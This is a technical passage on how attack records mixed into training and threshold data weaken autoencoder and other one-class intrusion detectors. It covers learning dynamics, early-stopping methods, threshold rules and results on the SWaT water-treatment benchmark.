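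The MNIST results of Beggel and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed. The standard autoencoder scored 0.69 with 1% contamination and 0.68 with 0.1%, or about six images. Perhaps six images were enough to lower the score, or perhaps the network would have scored about 0.7 without any. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no standard autoencoder trained on zeros alone. Attributing a small gap to contamination requires training the same network with and without the attacks.

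## Why normal data is learned first and attacks later

The calculations so far describe an autoencoder that has finished training. During training, its error on normal records usually falls sooner than its error on attacks, so a detector trained on contaminated data may work well for a while and then get worse. The tendency of a network to fit normal samples (inliers) before anomalous ones (outliers) is called the inlier-memorisation effect. It results largely from how much each class contributes to the loss, and it may not occur when attacks are numerous and alike.

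### How attacks come to dominate the loss

If Eₙ and Eₐ are the average errors of normal records and attacks, attacks supply this share of the loss:

αEₐ / (αEₐ + (1 − α)Eₙ)

Before training, the network's copies barely resemble its inputs, and normal and attack records often have similar errors. Suppose that 1% of the records are attacks and that both kinds start with an average error of 25. Attacks then account for 1% of the loss, so the network can reduce the loss substantially only by learning to copy normal records.

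Now suppose training has cut the normal error to 0.01 while the attack error is still 25. In every 100 records, the one attack contributes 25 and the 99 normal records together contribute 0.99, so the attack accounts for 96% of the loss. Copying every normal record perfectly would remove only the other 4%, so further training goes mostly into fitting attacks. At α = 1%, attacks account for half the loss once their error is 99 times the normal error.

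These shares exaggerate how much attacks influence any single update. Training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. A record's error is the square of the distance between the record and its copy, but its pull on the network's output grows only in proportion to the distance. An attack with an error of 25 is 5 away from its copy, and a normal record with an error of 0.01 is 0.1 away, so the attack pulls 50 times as hard, not 2,500 times. The 99 normal records would still outweigh the attack if they all pulled the same way, but once the network has fitted them, their remaining errors point in many directions and mostly cancel.

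In *GradStop*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured these pulls in an autoencoder trained on the cover dataset, in which 0.96% of the records are outliers. Normal records dominated the early updates because there were so many of them, although the average outlier had a larger gradient throughout. On another dataset, shuttle, AUROC fluctuated and declined as training continued, even though the loss kept falling. AUROC did not decline when they removed the outliers and retrained.

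### Where the idea came from

Beggel and colleagues had already described this sequence in 2019. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the error on the anomalies began to fall faster than the error on the normal images after a few hundred passes through the data (epochs). Kim, Hwang and colleagues named the effect in *ODIM* (2024, first posted in 2023). They borrowed the idea from research showing that classifiers tend to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones.

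Kim and colleagues' main example is Cardio, a medical dataset in which about a tenth of the records are outliers. They trained a variational autoencoder, which encodes each record as a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers, and recorded every sample's loss during training. Over the first 40 updates, the losses of normal records and outliers increasingly separated. By update 500, they overlapped so much that the two classes could hardly be told apart by loss. The researchers explain that normal records lie in dense regions of the data, where one change to the network improves the reconstruction of many records at once.

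They also show, for a simple linear model, that a record's expected squared gradient at the start of training grows with the fourth power of its size, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its features. An outlier with unusually large values can therefore have a disproportionate influence early in training. The choice of scaling matters because standardisation, which centres every feature on zero, tends to leave normal records small and outliers large. Rescaling every feature to between 0 and 1 gave an average AUROC of 0.790 on 30 datasets, against 0.760 with standardisation.

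### A theory of when the effect starts and ends

Kim and Kim tried to work out how long the effect lasts and what it depends on. Their autoencoder has one hidden layer and computes

F(x) = Aφ(Wx),

where W contains the encoder weights, A contains the decoder weights, and φ is a nonlinear function. Gradient descent adjusts W to reduce the squared reconstruction error, while A stays fixed. Each training record has the form

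xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ + oᵢ.

Here μ is the centre of the record's cluster, ξᵢ is an ordinary deviation from that centre, and oᵢ is an extra displacement, which is zero for normal records. The theory assumes that ordinary deviations are at most ε long and that outliers make up at most a fraction ρ of each cluster. An outlier is well separated if its displacement is longer than δ + 2ε, where δ is the distance between the two closest cluster centres. Further conditions limit the size of the records and displacements, and require the network to respond smoothly to changes in its weights.

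According to the theorem, a suitable learning rate gives a range of training steps during which every normal record has a lower reconstruction error than every well-separated outlier. The argument is that the network first learns the cluster centres and outputs something close to the centre of each record's cluster. This output is close to a normal record but omits an outlier's displacement from the centre, so the outlier has a higher error.

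According to the theorem, the range starts sooner when the smallest cluster has more records. It lasts longer when normal clusters are compact, far apart and similar in size, outliers are rare, and the starting weights already reproduce the cluster centres fairly well. The number of outliers the effect can separate depends on δ + 2ε, so outliers are easier to separate when normal clusters lie close together.

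However, the conditions in the full theorem contradict one another. Let M be the length of the longest outlier displacement, K the proof's upper bound on how much the network can stretch distances, and c = 2(ε + ρM) the accuracy with which it must copy the centres. Copying two centres that are δ apart this accurately requires Kδ ≥ δ − 2c. The theorem also requires δ > 2K(ε + M) + 2c. Together, these inequalities imply M < δ/2, but a well-separated outlier has a displacement longer than δ, so the theorem as written covers no well-separated outliers. The mechanism it describes is still plausible, but the evidence for that mechanism comes from simulations.

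Kim and Kim generated 2,000 points in two dimensions, with normal points in three clusters and outliers scattered between and around them. They trained both the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder with 32 hidden units. Because each input had only two numbers, no bottleneck kept the network from copying outliers, so any separation between normal points and outliers had to come from the order in which the network learned them. They measured the longest unbroken run of epochs with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

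| What they varied | Favourable setting | Epochs | Unfavourable setting | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within clusters | 1.0 | 372 | 4.0 | 193 |
| Largest cluster to smallest | 1:1 | 596 | 27:1 | 462 |
| Share of outliers | 3% | 391 | 25% | 94 |
| Error of the starting weights on the cluster centres | 0.40 | 472 | 0.60 | 362 |

All four results match the predicted directions. Raising the share of outliers from 3% to 25% also lowered the best AUROC from 0.968 to 0.929. Kim and Kim tried to make normal clusters more compact by using features from pre-trained models, and to improve the starting weights by averaging them over the first 50 updates. These changes had little practical benefit on real data, raising the ODIM method's average AUROC from 0.751 to 0.757 across the 57 datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for outlier detection.

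### Attacks that the network learns first

The outliers in those simulations were scattered, which makes it easier for the model to learn normal data first. *EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that scattered outliers pull the weights in conflicting directions, while normal records pull more consistently. The many flows in a port scan are similar, so their pulls add up instead of conflicting.

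In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) derived equations for how a nonlinear autoencoder with one hidden layer learns, using methods from statistical physics that stop short of a full proof. The network learns the principal directions of its training data one after another, starting with the one that has the most variance. In their simulations, the error fell in steps, levelling off as the network learned each direction. The equations also matched training on small photographs. The process is the same whether the variance comes from normal records or attacks.

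In the earlier linear example, the order of learning depends on how common the attacks are and how far they are shifted. Normal records have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along x₁, x₂ and x₃, and attacks differ from them only by a shift along x₃. The bottleneck is wide enough for all three directions. If 1% of records are attacks shifted by 5, the variance along x₃ is 0.26, so the network learns x₃ last. If 5% are attacks shifted by 10, the variance is 4.76, so it learns x₃ first.

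| Directions learned so far | Normal error (1% attacks, shift 5) | Attack error (1% attacks, shift 5) | Normal error (5% attacks, shift 10) | Attack error (5% attacks, shift 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: output is the average record | 5.01 | 29.51 | 5.26 | 95.26 |
| One | 1.01 | 25.51 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Two | 0.01 | 24.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the training data contains few attacks, detection improves until the network has learned both normal directions. If learning speed is proportional to variance, x₃ takes about four times as long to learn as x₂, which leaves a long period in which to stop training. The ratio is nearly 30 at α = 0.1% but only about 1.4 at 3%.

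When there are many distant attacks, the gap disappears as soon as the network learns its first direction. The best detector is then one that outputs the average record for every input. It would catch these attacks because they lie far from the average, but it would miss an attack whose values are ordinary individually and unusual only in combination.

Something similar happens in practice, though not necessarily for this reason. Zhang and colleagues report that on many datasets the untrained network may be the best detector. They report this for both autoencoders and DeepSVDD, a detector that learns to map normal records close to a single point.

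### Stopping early without labels

Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted the attacks. Engineers usually stop when the error on held-out data starts to rise. That rule is unreliable here because held-out data from the same recording probably contain the same kinds of attack, so the held-out error can keep falling while the detector gets worse. Engineers with labeled data could stop at the highest AUROC, but they could also use the labels to remove the attacks from the training data.

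Several methods look for a substitute signal in the losses themselves. ODIM fits two bell curves to the losses of individual records every ten updates and measures the distance between the curves. It stops when the largest distance so far has not grown for ten checks in a row, and returns to the weights that produced it. (Some data-cleaning methods also use these early losses to select records for removal.)

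EntropyStop measures how unevenly the total loss is spread over the records. It divides each record's error by the sum of all errors to get a share uᵢ, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ uᵢ log uᵢ.

With 100 records and equal errors, H is 4.61 (using natural logarithms). When one attack has an error of 25 and the other 99 records have errors of 0.01, H drops to 0.34. If the network then learns to copy the attack as accurately as the other records, H rises back to 4.61. The best time to stop training should therefore be near the minimum of H.

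After every update, Huang and colleagues compute H on a fixed random sample of the training data. They keep the weights that gave the lowest H, ignore drops that are small compared with the curve's fluctuations, and stop training after a set number of updates without a new minimum. According to an earlier version of the work, *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023), entropy indicates whether detection is getting better or worse, but not by how much.

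On 47 datasets, EntropyStop raised a simple autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.768 and its average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, from 0.299 to 0.364. Training took under 8% of the usual time on average, and on some large datasets it ended before one full pass through the data. In a related comparison, training to the end gave an average precision of 0.303 and EntropyStop gave 0.364, about half of the possible gain, since using labels to choose the best stopping point would have given 0.420.

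GradStop uses gradients instead, treating the records with the smallest gradients after each epoch as probably normal and those with the largest as probable outliers. It stops training when the gradients in the first group no longer agree in direction more than those in the second. Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.775 on the same 47 datasets, compared with 0.769 for EntropyStop and 0.758 for full training. But GradStop improved the autoencoder on only 24 of the datasets, and its average gain of 0.017 is no larger than the difference between the two studies' results for full training. Both studies also scored the same records they had trained on, whereas an intrusion detector has to score later traffic.

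All these rules assume that the records the autoencoder copies badly are the attacks. Entropy had a strong negative correlation with AUROC on just over half of the datasets, and a weak or positive one on the rest. Sometimes AUROC barely changed during training, so there was little to predict. In other cases, many records labelled normal had larger errors than the average outlier.

In network traffic, such records could come from a nightly backup. Suppose backups make up 0.5% of the flows and a port scan makes up 1%, and each differs from everyday traffic by 5 on a different feature that otherwise varies little. The scan adds about twice as much variance as the backups, so the network learns to copy it first. Backups therefore never have low errors while the scan still has high ones. If training stops before the network learns the scan, the network will also reconstruct backups badly, and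 every night's backup will either set off alarms or force the operator to raise the threshold.

Even common records can be copied poorly early in training. In the experiment by Beggel and colleagues, the network's copies of the normal digit were still inaccurate after 100 or 1,000 iterations. Training converged only after more than 4,000 epochs, by which time the error gap had closed.

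## How a narrower error gap becomes missed attacks

Contamination can lead to missed attacks in two ways. An autoencoder that has learned to copy attacks gives some of them lower errors than normal inputs, so it ranks inputs less accurately. And if engineers compute the alarm threshold from the same contaminated data, the high errors of the planted attacks raise it. The higher threshold can do more damage than the less accurate ranking, and it can do so even when the autoencoder still separates attacks from normal inputs almost perfectly.

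### Measuring the error gap

The following invented example compares the two effects. It uses the natural logarithms of reconstruction errors because the errors are often skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. *Kitsune* (2018), which describes an intrusion detector built from several small autoencoders, similarly suggests fitting the scores with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

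After training on clean data, the log errors of normal flows have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log errors of attacks have the same standard deviation and a mean of 4, so a typical attack has about 55 times the error of a typical normal flow. Contamination lowers the attack mean to 2.5, which reduces that ratio to about 12.

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the two means, but how much it falls depends on the scale. It falls by 38% on log errors, from 4 to 2.5, and by 79% on raw errors, from 88 to 18, because a few attacks with huge errors largely determine the raw mean.

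Dividing the difference by the spread makes it independent of the units:

d = (mₐ − mₙ) / √((sₐ² + sₙ²)/2)

Here mₐ and mₙ are the mean errors of attacks and normal inputs, and sₐ and sₙ are their standard deviations. Since both standard deviations are 1 in the example, d also falls from 4 to 2.5. A wider spread would also lower d. If the means stayed 4 apart but both standard deviations grew to 1.6, d would again be 2.5.

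Overlap is the area under both bell curves. It is 0% if the classes have no error values in common and 100% if their distributions are identical. Contamination raises it from 4.6% to 21% in the example. Overlap equals the lowest sum of false-negative rate and false-alarm rate that any threshold can achieve here. After contamination, the threshold that achieves this minimum is 1.25, halfway between the means, where the detector misses 10.6% of attacks and flags 10.6% of normal flows.

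AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal input, depends only on d when the two bell curves have equal spread:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It falls only from 0.998 to 0.961. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the errors, so AUROC is the same for raw and log errors.

A large change near the top of the ranking accompanies that small drop. In a million flows with 1,000 attacks, the average attack has about 2,300 normal flows ranked above it before contamination and 38,500 afterwards. If analysts inspected the 1,000 highest-scoring flows, they would find about 710 of the attacks before contamination and 250 afterwards.

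Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) point out in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that AUROC weights all thresholds equally, even though most would produce far too many false alarms in practice. Experts told them that antivirus products can tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 or less. At that rate, the detector in the example catches 61% of attacks before contamination and 11% afterwards.

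One alternative to the full AUROC is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Another is the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest false-alarm rate that operators could handle, as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends. The choice of metric affects how good a detector appears. In *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), AUROC usually fell between 0.75 and 0.99, while nDCG, which gives more credit for attacks ranked near the top, typically ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. A small drop in AUROC is therefore poor evidence that contamination did little harm.

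### Narrowing from both sides

The gap can narrow because attack errors fall or because normal errors rise. In the linear autoencoder described earlier, both happened when the network encoded the attacks in place of a normal direction. When the network had spare capacity, only the attack errors fell.

In *Robustness of ML-Enhanced IDS to Stealthy Adversaries*, Wong and Emanuello (2021) trained an autoencoder on network flows from UNSW-NB15, a synthetic intrusion dataset, and added attacks from the exploits class to the training data. With 0.75% contamination, the main change was fewer detected exploits. With 1.5%, the errors for exploits had shifted lower, and some benign flows in the tail of the distribution had errors above the best threshold.

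However, each result came from a single run. Wong and Emanuello also had to remove benign flows to reach 1.5%, which left far fewer destination ports in the training data. Losing that benign data may also have changed the errors.

If engineers keep an old threshold, the effect of a narrower gap depends on whether normal errors rose or attack errors fell. Suppose the mean log error of normal flows rises from 0 to 1.5 while that of attacks stays at 4. The scaled gap is again 2.5, and AUROC is again 0.961. A threshold of 2.33, which gave 1% false alarms after clean training, still misses only 4.7% of attacks, but it now flags about 20.4% of normal flows. Raising the threshold until false alarms return to 1% makes the detector miss 43% of attacks, the same share as if attack errors had fallen instead.

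### From the gap to the number of missed attacks

Engineers who accept false alarms on 1% of normal traffic can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal errors. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) follows this rule for underwater sensors, using held-out data that contain only normal readings. In the example, the 99th percentile is 2.33. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks with log errors below it:

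After clean training: Φ(2.33 − 4) = 4.7%

After contaminated training: Φ(2.33 − 2.5) = 43%

The loss is large because the threshold used to lie in the lower tail of the attack errors and now lies close to their middle.

This calculation assumes that the engineers have clean data for the threshold. If they have only the training data, and 5% of it consists of attacks, the 99th percentile is the value t at which 1% of the mixture lies above it:

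0.95 [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.05 [1 − Φ(t − 2.5)] = 0.01

The solution is about 3.37. Only 19% of attacks have errors above that, so the detector misses 81%.

The table applies these rates to a million flows, of which 1,000 are attacks. Attacks are rarer in this later traffic than in the training data, as they might be if a port scan ran while engineers were recording the training data. The third row adds a case where the autoencoder trained on clean data but the engineers computed the threshold from data containing 5% attacks.

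| Training data | Data for the threshold | Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.33 | 47 | 9,990 | 0.998 |
| Contaminated | Clean | 2.33 | 431 | 9,990 | 0.961 |
| Clean | Contaminated | 4.84 | 800 | Fewer than 1 | 0.998 |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | 3.37 | 807 | 379 | 0.961 |

Contaminating only the data used to set the threshold does almost as much damage as contaminating all the data. A 99th-percentile threshold flags 1% of the data used to compute it. If 5% of those data are attacks, at most a fifth of the attacks can lie above the threshold, however well the autoencoder separates them from normal data. More generally, a threshold that flags a share q of data with contamination ratio α can flag at most q/α of the attacks in those data. Later attacks with the same error distribution will evade the threshold at least as often.

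When α is smaller than q, this limit no longer applies, but contamination can still raise the threshold. With attacks at 2.5 and α = 1%, the detector misses 52% of attacks instead of 43%.

### How different threshold rules respond

The choice of percentile matters a great deal. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of training errors as the threshold. Beggel and colleagues mention using either the largest training error or a high percentile such as the 90th, and describe the percentile as more robust. The next table keeps the attack mean at 2.5 and changes only the threshold rule and the data used to set it. In the last row, the threshold is the 99th percentile of a bell curve fitted to the log errors.

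| Threshold rule | Missed, clean data | False-alarm rate, clean data | Missed, 5% attacks | False-alarm rate, 5% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 11% | 10% | 17% | 6.2% |
| 95th percentile | 20% | 5% | 34% | 1.8% |
| 99th percentile | 43% | 1% | 81% | 0.04% |
| 99.9th percentile | 72% | 0.1% | 98% | Under 0.001% |
| Fitted bell curve | 43% | 1% | 61% | 0.28% |

Setting the threshold at a lower percentile is safer because attacks can still score above it, but it causes more false alarms even without contamination. Detectors tuned for very few false alarms are therefore the most vulnerable to contamination.

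In this example, planted attacks affect the fitted curve less than they affect the 99th percentile because they change the curve only through its mean and standard deviation. They raise the mean to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 1.14, which moves the threshold to 2.77. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) also sets its threshold from a mean and standard deviation, after removing extreme outliers from the validation errors. That step would probably remove attacks with very large errors, but not those that the network has partly learned to copy.

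Setting the threshold at the largest training error is the riskiest rule. The threshold is then at least as high as the error of any attack in the training data, so none of those attacks can set off an alarm. The Kitsune paper calls this rule naive and notes that it assumes entirely normal training data.

The maximum also depends on sample size, even when the data are clean. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, explain that if normal scores keep the same distribution and have no ties, a new normal input exceeds the largest of N validation scores, and so causes a false alarm, with probability 1/(N + 1). Their detectors analyse records of how programs, files and network connections interact. When they reduced one detector's validation data without retraining it, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. Collecting more data would reduce false alarms,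 but it would also give an attack more chances to enter the recording and raise the maximum.

Computing the threshold on a held-out validation set avoids the effects of overfitting, but not the effects of contamination if the set comes from the same recording as the training data.

### Evidence with the detector held fixed

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the effect of the threshold separately by keeping the same trained detector and setting the threshold on either clean or contaminated calibration data. The detectors were not autoencoders, but the argument about thresholds applies to any anomaly score.

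In tests on six image datasets, the target was false alarms on 1% of normal images. With 5% contamination in the calibration data, the average false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, and the same detector would have caught 1.96 times as many outliers with a clean calibration set. With 1% contamination, the ratio was 1.17. Raising the false-alarm target to 3% also reduced the ratio, to 1.45 with 5% contamination, which agrees with the pattern in the table of percentiles.

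Bashari and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. For n₀ normal samples and n₁ outliers in the calibration data, it is

q − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − q − F),

where q is the target false-alarm rate and F is the expected share of calibration outliers at or below the threshold. In the worked example, q is 0.01, F is 0.807 and n₁/n₀ is 5/95. For a large calibration set, the limit is about 0.04%, the same as the rate behind the 379 false alarms.

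Whether contamination raises or lowers the threshold depends on F. If outliers usually score higher than normal samples, F is less than 1 − q, and contamination makes the threshold too high. But if the detector reconstructs some attacks better than normal inputs, which can happen even after clean training, adding those attacks to the calibration data can lower the threshold and increase false alarms.

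### Why the failing detector looks quieter

When contamination affects both training and the threshold, the detector in the example catches only 193 attacks instead of 953, yet its other metrics improve. False alarms fall from 9,990 to 379, a larger proportional drop than in attacks caught, so precision rises from 8.7% to 34%. Accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.9%, and even F1 rises, from 0.16 to 0.25.

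Missed attacks don't appear in the alarm queue, so an operator who sees only the alarms might conclude that the new detector is better. There are fewer alarms to check, and a larger share of them are real. Some of the missed attacks may also enter the next training set.

An unexpectedly low alarm rate can be a sign of contaminated training data. The contaminated threshold flags 1% of the training data but only 0.06% of the later traffic, so an engineer who expected about 1% should investigate the difference. A change in normal behaviour could also explain it. If attacks also made up 5% of later traffic, with the same errors as before, the detector would flag exactly 1% of it and the alarm rate would look normal.

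### When tuning turns misses into false alarms

Engineers who have clean, labelled data can lower the threshold to recover missed attacks. In the example, lowering it to 0.83 after contaminated training returns the false-negative rate to its original 4.7%. The detector then flags about 204,000 normal flows instead of 9,990, and precision falls from 8.7% to under 0.5%.

If the threshold is tuned for the best F1, contamination increases both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose attacks make up 20% of the labelled data. Before contamination, the best threshold is about 2.33, the same as the 99th percentile. Afterwards it is about 1.64, and the detector misses 20% of attacks and flags 5% of normal flows. Precision on the labelled data is then 80%, but if only 0.1% of live traffic consists of attacks, the detector will raise roughly 50,000 false alarms per million flows while catching about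 800 attacks.

Both outcomes occur in experiments. Nkashama and colleagues tested several detectors on KDDCUP, an old network benchmark, using thresholds tuned for the best F1. As contamination increased, a detector that scores inputs with a learned energy function kept its recall near 99% but lost precision. A plain autoencoder lost both.

Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold for each contaminated detector, using the same clean labelled data each time. This keeps threshold errors from obscuring damage to the model, but they acknowledge that it may underestimate failures in real systems, where the same faulty records can also reach the calibration data. Their experiment is closer to the second row of the worked example's table than to the fourth. They also warn that a low false-negative rate can hide a loss of precision.

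A comparison of contaminated detectors therefore needs to report how the researchers set each threshold. If they re-tuned it with labels, stable recall may mean the contamination lowered precision instead. If they set it from contaminated data, a drop in false alarms may be caused by the same contamination that weakened the detector.

### What each error costs an operator

If analysts spend ten minutes investigating each false alarm, the 9,990 false alarms in the example require 1,665 hours of work. Even the undamaged detector produces more than ten false alarms for every attack it catches. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that an effective intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. When attacks are rare, flagging even a small percentage of normal traffic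 can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks.

The cost of a missed attack varies much more. A missed port scan may have no consequences, while a missed intrusion could let a spy stay in the network for months or allow an attacker to damage a water treatment plant. One way to choose a threshold is to minimise the total cost,

C = c_m × missed attacks + c_f × false alarms,

where c_m is the average cost of a missed attack and c_f the cost of a false alarm. Compared with the clean detector, the fully contaminated one avoids 9,611 false alarms but misses 760 more attacks. It is cheaper only if missing an attack costs less than about 13 false alarms, or a little over two hours of an analyst's time. Few operators would value a serious intrusion so low, although some might value a port scan that way.

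Many teams cannot investigate every alarm. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of fraud analysts who can check only a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases each day. Such a team is harmed by the worse ranking but not by a contaminated threshold, because it doesn't need a threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the extra alarms would rank below the cases the team has time to inspect.

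Counting missed flows can also overstate or understate the harm, since one attack may produce many flows and a single alarm may be enough to reveal it. Moon and colleagues therefore also report campaign coverage, the share of attack campaigns in which the detector correctly flags at least one item. If an attack consists of ten flows and the detector independently has an 81% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all ten is only 12%. But flows from the same attack often resemble one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all ten have nearly the same error, the detector will usually flag all of them or none, and the chance of missing the whole attack stays close to 81%.

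## Measured losses in autoencoders and other one-class detectors

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues compared eleven anomaly detectors trained on data from a water treatment testbed with attacks mixed in. When they added randomly chosen attack records equal to 10% of the normal data, the F1 of an ordinary autoencoder fell from 0.867 to about 0.566. The F1 of an autoencoder that reads sequences of records fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 when they added only 1%. Several simpler detectors lost almost nothing, but they had caught fewer attacks to begin with.

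### The water treatment benchmark

The testbed, SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), is a small working treatment plant for security research. According to *Coupled Attention Networks for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023), it ran for 11 days, with attacks on four of them, and produced one row of sensor and actuator readings per second. Ozbek and colleagues used 395,298 normal rows and 54,621 attack rows, each with 44 features. For all but one of the detectors, they randomly assigned 70% of the rows to training, 15% to setting thresholds and 15% to testing. These detectors trained only on the normal rows in the training portion, about 277,000, and the contamination came from the attack rows in that portion.

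The researchers injected randomly chosen attack rows, injected the attack rows closest to the average normal row (similarity-targeted injection), or added noise to the features. They tested each method at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% with three random seeds, and chose every threshold to maximise F1 on clean, labelled data. The table shows the results after clean training and the largest fall in average F1 across all methods and budgets.

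| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in copying 30 consecutive rows | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 |
| LOF (local outlier factor) | Density around a row compared with density around its 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| ABOD (angle-based outlier detection) | Variation in the angles between 10 neighbours, seen from the row | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
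| Autoencoder | Error in copying one row | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| KNN (k-nearest neighbours) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM (support vector machine) | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | Error after projection onto the principal directions | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 |
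| HBOS (histogram-based outlier score) | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF (cluster-based local outlier factor) | Distance from clusters of training rows | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a row | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 |
| MCD (minimum covariance determinant) | Distance from a centre that ignores extreme rows | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 |

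About 12% of the rows are attacks, so a detector that flagged every row would have an F1 of 0.22. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD fell to between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than flagging every row. PCA had the highest worst-case F1, at 0.77, followed by HBOS at 0.76 and the one-class SVM at 0.75.

These scores are based on rows, and a single attack may supply most of the attack rows. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes 36 attacks in the SWaT data. The paper shortens one event to 550 seconds, the average length, because every detector's score depended on whether it caught that event. If the other 35 attacks averaged 550 seconds, the long event at its original length accounts for about 65% of the attack rows. A detector that stopped recognising only this event would have a false-negative rate of at least 0.65.

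The clean baseline may also be contaminated. The benchmark has 449,919 rows, the same number that *Coupled Attention Networks* gives for the attack days alone, so its normal rows probably come from the pauses between attacks. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* points out that the plant may take time to recover after an attack ends, so some rows labelled normal may still show the attack's effects.

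### How the two autoencoders responded

The ordinary autoencoder's F1 score fell gradually as the budget for random injection rose. Its layers have 256, 128 and 64 units, so even the narrowest is wider than the 44 inputs, and bottleneck size did not stop the model from copying attacks. Early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the units during training, may have slowed this.

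Ozbek and colleagues searched 426 configurations for this autoencoder. They ranked the finalists partly by F1 on validation data after 10% similarity-targeted injection, so the configuration they chose had already shown some resistance to contamination. An autoencoder tuned only on clean data might do worse under contamination.

Its false-negative rate stayed comparatively low under contamination, even though its F1 fell by a third. Re-tuning the threshold on clean labels can cause this by reducing misses but adding false alarms. If recall stayed at 0.80, an F1 of 0.566 would mean that precision had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.44. The detector would then flag 14% of normal rows instead of 0.6%, which would raise false alarms in an attack-free day from about 8 minutes to 3.4 hours. A plant without labelled attacks could not re-tune its threshold this way, so its detector would probably miss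 more attacks.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) autoencoder, which processes a sequence one step at a time, missed many more attacks after random injection. F1 fell by 0.441 at the smallest budget, 1%, and by at most 0.442 at larger budgets. Similarity-targeted injection did much less harm at budgets up to 5%.

That result needs caution because some of the planted attack rows also appear in the LSTM autoencoder's test data. The researchers trained the LSTM autoencoder on the early part of the normal days and tested it partly on the second half of the attack days. But they took the planted rows from the other detectors' training portion, which is a random selection from all the attacks.

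With about 348,000 normal training rows, a 1% budget adds about 3,500 attack rows, or 6% of the attack rows in the dataset. A test window with 30 attack rows would then contain, on average, about two that the sequence model had been trained on as normal. The ordinary autoencoder's training data included none of its test rows. The added attack rows also came from scattered times, so the windows built from them did not resemble real attack sequences. The fall to 0.440 shows that the sequence model is fragile under this procedure, but comparing it with the ordinary autoencoder is not a fair test of sequence models.

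Feature noise had little effect on any detector, probably because the noise was so small. At 0.15 standard deviations, it adds only 2.25% to the variance of an altered row. With a tenth of the rows altered, it raises the variance of the whole training set by about 0.2%. Larger or coordinated changes could do more damage.

Optimised poisoning is a separate question. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data withstood it, but the researchers retrained the detector continually and generated poison samples instead of inserting recorded attacks.

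### Detectors that rely on a few neighbours

Random injection at 1% cut F1 from 0.876 to about 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN and from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD. Each detector scores a row by comparing it with a few of the closest training rows, so a few planted attacks can determine the score of a later attack, even if they make up a tiny share of the training set.

Suppose a KNN detector scores each row by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. After clean training, a typical normal row scores 1, and an attack 10 units from all the normal data scores 10. If the training data also contains five similar attacks, all within 0.5 of the new one, the new attack scores 0.5 or less and looks more normal than a typical normal row. Adding a million more normal rows would not raise the attack's score.

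The benchmark had enough planted rows for this to happen. To save time, Ozbek and colleagues trained KNN, LOF and ABOD on 50,000 rows. At a 1% budget, about 495 of these would be attacks. If the long event accounts for 65% of the attack rows, about 320 would come from it and about five from each of the other attacks. The long event would then have far more planted rows than the 5 to 20 neighbours these detectors use. This would also explain why all three had false-negative rates above roughly 0.70 in at least one condition.

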